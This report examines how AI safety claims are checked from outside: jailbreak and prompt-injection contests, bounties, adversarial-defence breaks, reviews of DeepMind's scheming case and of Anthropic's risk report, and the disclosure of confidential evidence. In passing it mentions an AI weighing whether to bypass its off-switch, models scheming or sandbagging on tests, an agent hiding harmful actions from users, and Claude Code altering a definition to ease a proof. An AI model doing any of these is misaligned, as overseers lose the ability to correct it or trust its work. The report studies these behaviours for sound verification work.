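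A formal proof of this would take only a few lines, and nobody is likely to find a mistake in it. The weak point is the assumption that the person always decides correctly. Suppose the system assigns a 99% probability to u being 10 and a 1% probability to it being −10. Acting at once is worth 9.8 on average. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability q, waiting is worth 9.9 − 10q, which is less than 9.8 when q exceeds 1%. A confident system would then estimate that bypassing the switch is better. Reviewers of such a theorem should spend most of their time on its assumptions about people.

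Other candidates for formalisation include quantilizers, a method for stopping an AI system from pushing its goal to extremes, and logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. The mathematician mentioned above has proposed a public collection that would include small test lemmas for each definition and files for Comparator. AI would write most of the proofs, but the definitions and theorem statements would be written by hand because the mathematician had seen Claude Code change a definition to make a theorem easier to prove. The proposal asked for between $7,000 and $30,000 and had attracted no bids.

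## Open contests and bounties for breaking safety claims

People can also be paid to try to break a safety claim. An open contest invites outsiders to attack a system under published rules until a deadline, while a bounty may stay open for years. Both can reach people a company would never have thought to hire. Kahn reports that the best performer in Gray Swan's original contests was a lawyer from Melbourne who was good at getting models to break their rules. If nobody succeeds, that can be strong evidence for the safety claim or almost none, depending on how the organisers set up the contest.

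### Six choices in one contest

In February 2025, Anthropic asked the public to attack Claude 3.5 Sonnet while it was protected by an early version of Anthropic's classifiers. Anthropic's account of the challenge covers the choices any organiser of such a contest has to make.

| Choice | What Anthropic decided |
|---|---|
| The claim | No single strategy gets detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions about chemical weapons |
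| What attackers may know and do | They could talk to the system and have a program grade each answer, but not inspect the classifiers |
| What counts as a break | Passing all eight levels, with a higher standard for a universal jailbreak |
| The prize | $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak |
| The time limit | Seven days |
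| Publication | Totals, the winners' names and a general description of what worked |

The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 exchanges with the model. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants did on the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000. A five-day contest would not have refuted the claim. Anthropic did not announce the prizes until the third day, though, so the money may have mattered as much as the extra time.

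The result of a contest can depend on what counts as a break. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a bounty on a prototype. Anthropic invited 405 people, of whom 183 took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that worked on ten questions. None of the reports the researchers counted answered all ten questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. When the researchers required detail similar to the unprotected model's, nobody got more than six answers. Participants did extract some harmful information, so the prototype would have failed if a single answer had counted as a break.

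The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed by this choice, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also have exposed a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues argue that a non-expert trying to build a weapon would need reliable, detailed answers to many questions. That is a sensible reason to worry most about universal jailbreaks, but someone who already knows most of the steps may need only one answer.

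One report seemed to contain all ten answers. Because of a programming mistake, the system had sent up to 128 more tokens (words or parts of words) after a classifier flagged the output. The researchers did not count this as a universal jailbreak because the classifiers had worked. But the public needs to know whether the whole system is safe, and this report would have counted against a claim that it was.

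Some rules of the February challenge made attacks easier than they would be in practice. Participants had a program that told them whether an answer about chemical weapons was correct, which real attackers lack, and Anthropic left its classifiers unchanged all week, though it could have fixed each weakness as it appeared. If the classifiers had withstood every attack under these rules, that would have been stronger evidence than withstanding attacks without them. But participants could not examine the classifiers, so even if every attack had failed, the challenge would have provided little evidence that the classifiers could stop someone who had stolen a copy of them.

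Prizes affect where people direct their effort. A contest for human attackers in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) paid $200 for the shortest successful prompt on each challenge, so people had a reason to continue after the first success. OpenAI's first bounty on GPT-5's biological safeguards, by contrast, reserved its top prize of $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak.

Outsiders can judge a contest's result only if the organizers publish details such as how many people attacked the system, which may be far fewer than signed up. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports on a ten-day contest with 504 registrations, in which only 217 people attempted any of the 11 tasks. About 98% of those 217 solved the introductory task and 34% solved the last one, so a contest with only the easier tasks would have given a poor idea of what the participants could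 do.

### Rival cryptographers and the fall of SIKE

Cryptographers have run open contests for decades. In 2016 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for encryption and signature methods that would resist quantum computers, and in 2017 it accepted 69 designs. Each team had to publish its design in full, so attackers knew everything except the secret keys.

The competitors were good attackers because they understood designs like their own and wanted their rivals to lose. Jintai Ding, a designer of the signature method Rainbow, and colleagues developed attacks that exposed serious weaknesses in a rival, LUOV, and NIST dropped LUOV in 2020. In 2022 Ward Beullens, one of LUOV's designers, published an attack on Rainbow, by then a finalist. The attack could recover a secret key of the smallest proposed size in a weekend on a laptop.

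SIKE, a method that lets two computers agree on a secret key, lasted longer. David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed the underlying idea in 2011. Microsoft, which had researchers on the SIKE team, offered $50,000 to anyone who could break a version with smaller numbers. On 5 July 2022, NIST named SIKE as one of four candidates it would study further.

Less than four weeks later, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven in Belgium posted an attack. They solved Microsoft's challenge in about six minutes using a single processor core. Breaking a key of the smallest size intended for real use took about an hour.

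Their attack relied on a theorem that Ernst Kani had published in 1997, in an area of geometry that few cryptographers knew well. People had looked for weaknesses in SIKE and the idea behind it for 11 years, but most of them had similar training and were likely to miss the same things. There had also been a warning in 2017, when Christophe Petit showed that the extra information SIKE's users send each other was enough to break some variants of the method, though not SIKE itself.

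The attack still came before NIST had made SIKE a standard, so the competition worked in that important respect. Companies that release a new AI model every few months can't expose each version to years of public attacks. They also keep most details of their safeguards secret, so outside attackers start with much less information than Castryck and Decru had.

### Published defences that failed

Research on image classifiers produced similar surprises more quickly. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a classifier give the wrong label. Researchers proposed many defences and typically reported that their own attacks against these defences had failed.

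Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, re-examined nine defences that a leading machine learning conference had just accepted. Seven worked at least partly by disrupting the search methods that attackers normally used, so the harmful alterations still existed but were harder to find. The researchers adapted their attacks to these seven defences and broke six completely and one partially.

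In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramer, Carlini, Brendel and Madry (2020) broke 13 more defences, even though most of the researchers who proposed them had tried to test them with attacks adapted to the defence. In 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second* did the same kind of testing on 12 defences for language models. Attacks had almost never succeeded in the original evaluations of most of these defences, but adapted attacks got past most of the 12 more than 90% of the time.

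A defence by Aleksander Madry's group at MIT did much better. In 2017 the group challenged the public to attack a network that recognised handwritten digits, and it later released the network so that attackers could examine every number in it. The group's own strongest attack had reduced the network's accuracy to just under 90%, and several years of outside entries lowered this only to about 88%. Because the attackers had full access and competed on a public leaderboard, the small drop is good evidence for the original figure. But the figure applies only to alterations below a fixed size, in small pictures of digits.

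People who design a defence tend to test it against the attacks they had in mind, while an outsider can start from the defence and look for attacks it overlooks. The difference between these cases has little to do with how hard the original researchers tried.

### A contest decided by counterexamples

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, an AI alignment nonprofit, ran a contest for ways to elicit latent knowledge, which means getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people can't check. The contest did not require a working system.

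The centre's standard example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the people watching will think the diamond is still there. The AI may know it is gone. Its developers would like to train a "reporter", a part of the system that truthfully answers questions about what the AI knows. They can reward correct answers in cases they understand, but a reporter that says what a person watching the camera would believe would earn the same reward. Its answers would differ from a truthful reporter's only when the person is wrong, and those are the cases where the developers need the truth.

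Entrants proposed training methods meant to produce the truthful reporter. The judges could defeat a proposal just by describing a plausible way training could produce the other reporter. One counterexample to favouring the simpler reporter is an AI that thinks about vaults so differently from people that translating its knowledge is harder than predicting what people will believe.

The centre received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000, and published counterexamples to the main approaches. Nobody solved the problem or won the largest advertised prize of $50,000, so most of the money went to people whose proposals had failed in an instructive way.

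This rule is much stricter than any in the contests on released models, because a proposal survives only if nobody can imagine how it would fail. A defeated proposal might still work in practice, since the scenario in the counterexample may never occur. The rule suits early theoretical work, where an objection takes a few hours of thought and the organisers can publish it safely, which is harder to do with a working jailbreak for a released model.

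### Contests and bounties since 2025

AI companies, security firms and government institutes now run such contests regularly. The table compares four of them.

| Contest | Effort | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public challenge, February 2025 | 339 people, about 3,700 hours | One universal jailbreak |
| AI Agent Red Teaming Challenge, March and April 2025 | 1.8 million attempts | More than 60,000 |
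| Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, with results in March 2026 | 464 people, 271,588 attempts | 8,648 |
| Bounty on Anthropic's newest classifiers, with results in January 2026 | About 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts | No universal jailbreak and one lesser "high-risk vulnerability" |

The numbers of successes are not comparable. In the second row's contest, an attempt counted as a success if it made an AI agent break just one of its rules. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that this contest had $171,800 in prizes and sponsorship from the UK AI Security Institute and several leading companies. The contest rewarded speed, first breaks and the total number of breaks, so participants had good reason to collect many easy successes.

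The third contest, which Gray Swan ran with companies and government institutes, tested indirect prompt injections, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page. Its rule for success was narrower, generally requiring that the agent do something harmful and then hide it from the user in its final reply (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). Participants broke all 13 models, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

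The organisers gave each model a random alias so that its reputation would not influence who attacked it. They also let attackers see the whole conversation and the exact action they had to trigger, which real attackers would rarely know. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks. That claim is too strong if it covers better attackers than those who took part. Breaks also rose roughly in line with attempts until the end of the three weeks, so there was no sign that participants had run out of ideas.

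A few skilled people disproportionately influenced the results. The researchers identified five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked in several scenarios, and four of those groups each came entirely from one person. If those four people had not taken part, some of the models would have looked safer.

Skilled attackers may be getting harder to find. In Gray Swan's first contest, in September 2024, participants could usually jailbreak even the best-protected models within about a day. Matt Fredrikson, the company's chief executive, told Kahn that models have since become much more robust and that attacking agents takes more technical skill, so fewer people are able and willing to do it. Gray Swan now offers training for beginners. In its October 2026 contest, sponsored by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, the company released new scenarios every week until 2 November.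 If a future contest has few successful attacks, outsiders will need to know whether the models improved or the strongest attackers stayed away.

OpenAI has moved from limited bounties towards a permanent one. Its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) asked for one prompt to get answers to ten questions about biology and chemistry. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reduced this to five questions and covered the model only in the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Getting answers to five questions is probably easier than getting answers to ten of similar difficulty, so if the model withstood the newer test, that would be stronger evidence of its safety, but only in that product.

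In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and doubled the reward to $50,000. Participants must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The announcement gives no figures for participants, attempts or successes in the earlier rounds, so the public can't tell whether OpenAI raised the reward because of stronger safeguards, a lack of interest or something else.

### What changed after the attacks

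Anthropic redesigned its classifiers based on the weaknesses that testers had found. Cunningham and colleagues report 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the older system, including four universal jailbreaks that took an average of 27 hours to find. The newest system had one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 queries, a drop from 0.019 to 0.005 per thousand queries.

The improvement is less certain than those rates suggest. If the newest system were no better than the old one, testers would find about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 queries, and would still find one or none about 12% of the time. The bounty's rules and questions also changed between versions. The latest test found no universal jailbreaks, which is encouraging, but a longer test would give a much clearer answer.

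Attacks from outside any contest can have larger consequences. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government's letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. To comply, the company disabled both models for all customers.

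The cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a jailbreak that made Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, supply code to exploit one. In *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, Poireault (2026) reports that Anthropic replied that the method had not exposed any abilities unique to its most powerful models. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that, according to Anthropic, blocks the jailbreak more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

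Nobody had agreed beforehand how severe a jailbreak had to be to justify withdrawing a model. Anthropic has since published a draft severity scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. According to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards*, the scale has five levels. A rating depends on how much an attacker gains, how many kinds of task the jailbreak works on, how easily someone could turn it into a weapon and how easily others could discover it. Anthropic also opened a bounty for such jailbreaks.

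The 99% figure is for a known attack that Anthropic built the classifier to stop. The more important test is against an attacker who knows about the classifier and looks for a way around it, as it was for the defences that Athalye and colleagues broke.

### When every attempt fails

A simple formula shows how much a clean result can establish. Suppose that people make n independent attempts and each has the same probability r of succeeding. The chance that all of them fail is

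(1 − r)ⁿ.

If r is large, such a run of failures would be very unlikely. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of r for which the chance falls to 5%. When r is small, (1 − r)ⁿ is close to e^(−rn), and e^(−3) is about 0.05. So rn is about 3, and the bound is

r ≈ 3/n.

After 1,000 failed attempts, the bound is 0.3%. The rule is only approximate for small samples. For the ten alignment papers in Navaie's pilot, it gives 30%, close to the 27.8% Navaie obtained with a different formula.

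In Anthropic's first bounty, none of the 183 active participants found a universal jailbreak. If each participant counts as one attempt, at most about 1.6% of similar people would have succeeded. In the public challenge that followed, one of 339 entrants found one, or about 0.3%. The two results are compatible, because at a success rate of 0.3%, a group of 183 would find no universal jailbreak 58% of the time. The contests used different questions, and probably different versions of the classifiers, so the comparison is rough. But it shows how a system can go unbroken in a large bounty and then be broken within a week in a later contest.

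The formula also works with hours. Given the 1,736 hours spent on the latest classifiers, the true rate could be one universal jailbreak for every 580 hours of similar work. Fifteen people could do that much in a working week. This is a serious obstacle for a hobbyist, but a government or a well-funded criminal group could easily manage it.

A bigger problem than the arithmetic is that attempts may not be independent. A person who sends a thousand variations on one bad idea has made something closer to one attempt than a thousand. The intermediate version of Anthropic's classifiers received 569,000 queries in its bounty without a universal jailbreak. Treating each query as an independent attempt would put the success rate below about five in a million, but expert testers broke that version.

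The bound applies to attempts like those in the sample, by people with similar skills, tools and time, so it is little use for predicting how a better attacker would do. Before July 2022, for example, someone could have counted every failed attack on SIKE and calculated a tiny value of r. Castryck and Decru's method then worked every time, and once they had published it, other people could use it without understanding the geometry.

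Organisers can make a clean result more informative by recruiting specialists from several fields, letting some of them examine the safeguards and allowing automated tools. They can also measure how well the attackers search by planting a known weakness in a copy of the system, as maintainers can in a repository.

### What outside testers need

People who test a public AI system outside an official programme may face legal risk. Terms of service often forbid attempts to get around safeguards, and a company can close the account of anyone who tries. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre and colleagues (2024) asked companies to promise not to sue or suspend researchers who act in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find.

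Brundage and colleagues want both governments and companies to provide such protection. They would limit it to people who follow established practices, and they warn against leaving a gap in which nobody is liable for harm. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law. That policy doesn't prevent companies from suing, and it isn't clear that "security research" includes persuading a chatbot to give dangerous advice.

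Testers also need somewhere to report what they find. A traditional security bounty may reject a jailbreak because it does not involve breaking into a computer. In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for safety problems and abuse that do not qualify as security vulnerabilities. Anthropic accepts reports of certain universal jailbreaks that people come across on social media and other public sites.

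Reporting an attack to only one company is often not enough. Dziemian and colleagues took the 44 attacks in their collection that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 and tried them on the other models. Between 44% and 81% worked, depending on the model. A tester who told only Anthropic would have left users of all the other models exposed. Telling every company separately means finding the right contact and following different rules each time.

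*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard report and a central body that would pass it on to every company affected. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has played a similar role in software security since it opened in 1988. Dziemian and colleagues used a simpler arrangement for their contest. They gave each participating company the attacks on its own models and on openly available ones, and gave the British and American government institutes everything.

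Credit may matter as much as money to academics and people starting a career. Anthropic published the names of the four winning entrants in its February challenge. Gray Swan awards training certificates and invites its best performers to do further testing. A non-disclosure agreement like OpenAI's could discourage researchers who need to publish, who may include the specialists most likely to find something new.

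### Why companies set limits

Companies have good reasons not to publish everything. Anyone can reuse a jailbreak, and the answers it produces may themselves be dangerous. Dziemian and colleagues released their test environment but only 95 of their successful attacks, all against Qwen, a model anyone can download. None of the 95 had worked on a closed model.

Testing can also cause harm while it is under way. Gray Swan's public contests use only models with safeguards switched on, in simulated environments that the company monitors for signs of escape. A person must control every participating AI agent, and anyone who ignores an agent's misbehaviour faces a ban. The company tests unprotected models only in private contests, with participants it has vetted.

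Staff time is another constraint. *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, 2026) describes how GitHub split its bounty into a public and a private scheme. A company that cannot read all its reports may miss an important one, so a smaller group of proven testers could find more in practice. But people with unusual knowledge broke SIKE, and a private scheme that selects testers by their record may exclude a newcomer who knows the right theorem.

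These concerns justify withholding attacks and vetting some participants, but not withholding the rules, the number of active testers, the hours they spent or the number of breaks. Anthropic published nearly all of this for its February challenge, including the jailbreak that defeated its claim, without publishing a prompt others could copy.

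## Outside review when the evidence is confidential

Anthropic could keep the winning jailbreak from its February challenge secret because readers only needed to know that it had worked. Other safety claims depend on material that reviewers have to examine. For example, if a company says nobody could steal its model, a reviewer needs to see its security arrangements, but publishing them would help thieves.

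### What companies withhold and who sees it

Some confidential material could help people cause serious harm. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run the model without the company's safeguards. Records of tests on biological weapons may contain the answers that the safeguards should block. Companies also keep trade secrets, such as training methods, that competitors could copy. Brundage and colleagues accept that many details relevant to safety should stay confidential, and point out that the public would need experts to interpret them anyway.

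Companies can show confidential evidence to a few trusted people instead of publishing it, as they already do with financial auditors and potential buyers. The public then has to trust those people too, and the company usually chooses them.

Suppose a company can hire either a strict reviewer, who would catch 90% of flaws, or a lenient one, who would catch 30%. By the earlier formula, a reader who starts out 80% confident should be 98% confident after a clean report from the strict reviewer, but only 85% after one from the lenient reviewer. If the reader can't tell how strict the reviewer was, 85% is the safer figure, because a company that suspects a flaw has an incentive to hire the lenient one. Other people could repeat the work and find out how good the reviewer is if the evidence were public, but when it is confidential they have to rely mostly on the reviewer's reputation.

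### Six outsiders and DeepMind's safety case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. According to DeepMind, a model could cause such harm only if it had both situational awareness (an understanding of what it is and how people are using it) and stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans. DeepMind's tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked both, although by this argument lacking either would be enough to make it safe from scheming.

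Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) describe an outside review of this argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. The project involved people from the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, the nonprofit SaferAI, and City St George's, University of London. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They worked from DeepMind's published material and had no access to internal safety documents.

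Throughout the review, the reviewers tried to show that the model was not safe to deploy. They used Assurance 2.0, a method of dividing a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence, then looking for "defeaters", or reasons to doubt any of them. Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down doubts, so that the group would not settle on one person's view too early. They then checked the logic, worked out their own routes to severe harm and compared these with DeepMind's. Finally, they wrote three counter-cases, structured arguments that the original case fails.

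Many of the problems were in the wording of the claim.

| Part of the claim | What the reviewers could not determine |
|---|---|
| "Severe harm" | How much harm counts (they settled on losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties) |
| The AI system | Whether it was the model alone or also the tools, memory and monitors around it |
| "Internal deployment" | Whether the users would be DeepMind's staff or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees |
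| The purpose | Whether DeepMind had relied on the case when it decided to deploy the model |

These gaps resemble the faulty definitions of "resists" in the shutdown example. Even perfect evidence could not show that the model was safe until somebody decided what the claim meant.

The reviewers also attacked the reasoning behind the stealth requirement. DeepMind had argued that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from doing severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. The reviewers replied by citing two accidents that involved no stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012 bad code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. CrowdStrike is the better example, since Knight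 Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm. The accidents show that a single bad change can do major damage, but not how easily someone could get one through on purpose.

The reviewers rated DeepMind's tests somewhat higher. They thought the tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model did badly on those particular tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it would lack the same abilities in real use. They judged that two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported DeepMind's conclusion and two were weak evidence against it. DeepMind also had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

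One of the counter-cases sets a standard that no current AI system could meet. It cites the failure chance of around one in a billion that engineers typically aim for when a failure could be severe. By the 3/n rule, testers would need about three billion independent trials without a failure to support that figure. Navaie cites the same number from aviation but treats it only as an analogy, because nobody has failure statistics for AI like those that engineers have for aircraft. The reviewers are more convincing when they say that tests need support from other evidence, such as records of how the company controls changes to its models.

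DeepMind had only a small part in the review. Mary Phuong, who led the work on the safety case, clarified its main claim beforehand, and the company could comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers describe their work as a first response, with no sustained exchange in which they could have asked for missing material. They praise DeepMind for setting out its argument unusually clearly and releasing its tests, and say that the gaps reflect the state of the whole field.

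DeepMind had expected its case to cover the model's immediate successors for about four months, but the review appeared almost a year after the case did.

The reviewers saw only published material, so they could not tell whether DeepMind had withheld a document or never written it. They found no full list of hazards, for example, but DeepMind might have had one. Barrett and colleagues therefore recommend that companies publish the argument, its assumptions and its limits, and mark what they leave out. A company would say that further evidence exists and explain which part of the argument depends on it, so that readers could see which conclusions they were taking on trust. Where possible, it would also show the evidence to trusted reviewers.

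The reviewers worry that criticism like theirs could discourage companies from publishing safety cases at all. It might, since a company that publishes nothing gives critics much less to examine. Regulators or large customers could remove that advantage by requiring publication.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has had the kind of access that DeepMind's reviewers lacked. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August with redactions, supports its conclusion about the risk from misaligned models with eight claims, including that the models probably lack strong covert abilities, that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. The report also contains a review of the argument by Claude, but this is not an outside review because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

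METR's staff read the internal version. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their work "relatively lightweight" because they had only that document to work from. Anthropic had the right to redact their review or stop its publication, but did neither. The reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions while the company was checking the text.

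Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

The headline "METR agreed with Anthropic" would therefore be accurate but misleading. Limited capabilities become a weaker reason for confidence with every new model, and Anthropic is working hard to make its models more capable. If the next model is much stronger, METR's agreement about this one will provide little reassurance.

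The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would probably have been too confident in the monitoring, even if every sentence in that version was true. Anthropic may have had good security reasons for withholding the examples, but METR could still warn readers about the direction of the error without revealing details.

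According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's next assessment was more in-depth, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR had kept the right to disclose that evidence was redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. By contrast, METR had said of its earlier four-company report that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, no redacted information was important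 to its conclusions. Such notices let readers see how much they are relying on METR's judgement.

In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic's public report also sounded more certain than its private one. In August Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. Publishing that uncertainty would probably not have revealed anything confidential.

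In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company and has no authority that Anthropic could not take away. METR itself had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. SE Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated someone at the company under audit would generally have a conflict of interest.

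METR's record is some evidence that it isn't too friendly to Anthropic. Besides its criticisms in October and November, METR (2026) had objected in May that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR published both its original review and an updated one, explained the differences, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report. But this frankness doesn't resolve the problem of authority, because Anthropic could still end the arrangement if the criticism became too damaging.

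The terms have since improved. The Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk assessment team. The company also cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) of METR argues that reviewers should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Cotra thinks companies' claims about losing control of AI are still too vague for anyone to verify cleanly, so investigators should concentrate on producing new evidence. If they publish it, other companies can copy methods that work, and scientists with no stake in the industry can join the debate. Outsiders can also challenge a reviewer's interpretation of the data, though they would still have to trust that the reviewer was not lying about the data itself. METR's November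 assessment fell well short of this ideal because Anthropic had redacted so much.

### Two designs for partial openness

Navaie's proposed code for safety research, described earlier, includes a "disclosure ladder" with four levels. The ladder applies to each item separately, so a team can publish its test results while restricting access to the prompts that produced them.

| Level | What the researchers release |
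|---|---|
| L0, public | Code, data where the law allows, the testing software, overall results and a summary of what remains uncertain |
| L1, public with redactions | The same kinds of material without dangerous prompts, weights or details of attacks, plus a record of the reasons |
| L2, controlled access | Sensitive material, but only to vetted people who will try to replicate or break the result |
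| L3, delayed release | The existence of the material and the reason for the delay now, and the material itself once the risk has fallen |

Navaie compares this with the pharmaceutical industry, where companies keep their manufacturing methods secret but publish trial plans and data on side effects. Researchers who want to restrict an item would go through the following steps:

1. They form a committee with at least three members: the lead researcher, a safety reviewer who was not involved in the study and an outside expert.
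2. The committee describes who could misuse the item and how, and estimates how likely and how serious the harm would be.
3. It considers whether redaction or controlled access would be enough, chooses a level and sets a date or condition for reconsidering.
4. The members sign a public log entry that gives the level, the kinds of material withheld and the date for reconsidering.
5. Outsiders may challenge the decision. A new committee then reviews it, and at least half of its members must not have taken part in the first decision.

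The procedure makes it harder to use safety as an excuse for hiding embarrassing results, although the lead researcher, who has an interest in the outcome, still gets a vote. A company may also replace the outside expert with its own safety team if the necessary knowledge is a trade secret, but claims about catastrophic risk would still need a named outside reviewer.

The ladder determines what people may see but not how thoroughly anyone must check it. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can justify.

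| Level | What the auditors do | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Rely heavily on information from the company and mainly assess a particular system | The best existing practice, and the proposed minimum for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | See more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and consider risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
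| AAL-3 | Take still less for granted and examine a wider range of systems and procedures | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Investigate deeply enough to rule out any significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

An audit would begin with an agreed scope and level. The auditors would then get access suited to that level. Perhaps only some of them would read the most sensitive documents, at the company's offices. An AI system might summarise material too sensitive for even those auditors to read, although they would have to trust the summary. The company could correct factual errors in the draft but not influence its conclusions. Its board, and in some cases a regulator, would receive the full report, while the public might get a redacted one. The report would list its assumptions and lapse automatically if any of them stopped being true.

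On this scale, METR's October review was probably no higher than AAL-1, because it relied entirely on a document Anthropic had written. The eleven-week assessment was closer to AAL-2. Neither could have ruled out deception by the company. Readers told only that "METR reviewed the report" would not know how different the two were.

The designs work best together. A company could use the ladder to tell readers what material it had withheld, and the auditors could state an assurance level to show how closely they had examined that material.

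### Weaknesses in cryptography that nobody has described

A recent announcement is a good test of both designs. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose. They did not name the algorithms and are not publishing their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries.

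The companies claimed that some widely used cryptography is weaker than people thought. They also claimed that the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers.

Selected reviewers can check the claim of weakness fairly easily, because one competent person can confirm it by studying a working attack. *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that on 2 December three US federal bodies, including the National Security Agency, announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The government's warning is some evidence that the findings are real, and so is the fact that two rival companies found weaknesses separately.

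The reassuring claims are harder to confirm. The three federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat, but that judgement depends partly on how soon somebody else could discover and use the weaknesses, which studying the attack cannot settle. If two companies found weaknesses within months, a third laboratory may soon do the same.

The National Security Agency's own notice that day sounded more worrying. In it, The Rupture Brief reports, the agency called the discoveries "a significant threat". Both descriptions could be true, since a serious threat can take time to arrive. But people who know nothing about the attack cannot tell how urgently they should act.

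Under Navaie's ladder, sharing the findings with the US government would count as controlled access. The companies have also met part of the public log requirement by disclosing that they are withholding something and giving a general reason. But no named committee signed the decision, outsiders have no formal way to appeal, and the companies gave no date or condition for reconsidering. Both plan to finish moving their own systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027. That would be a natural time to review the decision, although other organisations may need longer to switch.

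The assurance levels are less useful here because they are meant for audits of a whole company or its systems. They still raise a question the public can't yet answer: how much the US agencies examined for themselves and how much they accepted from the companies.

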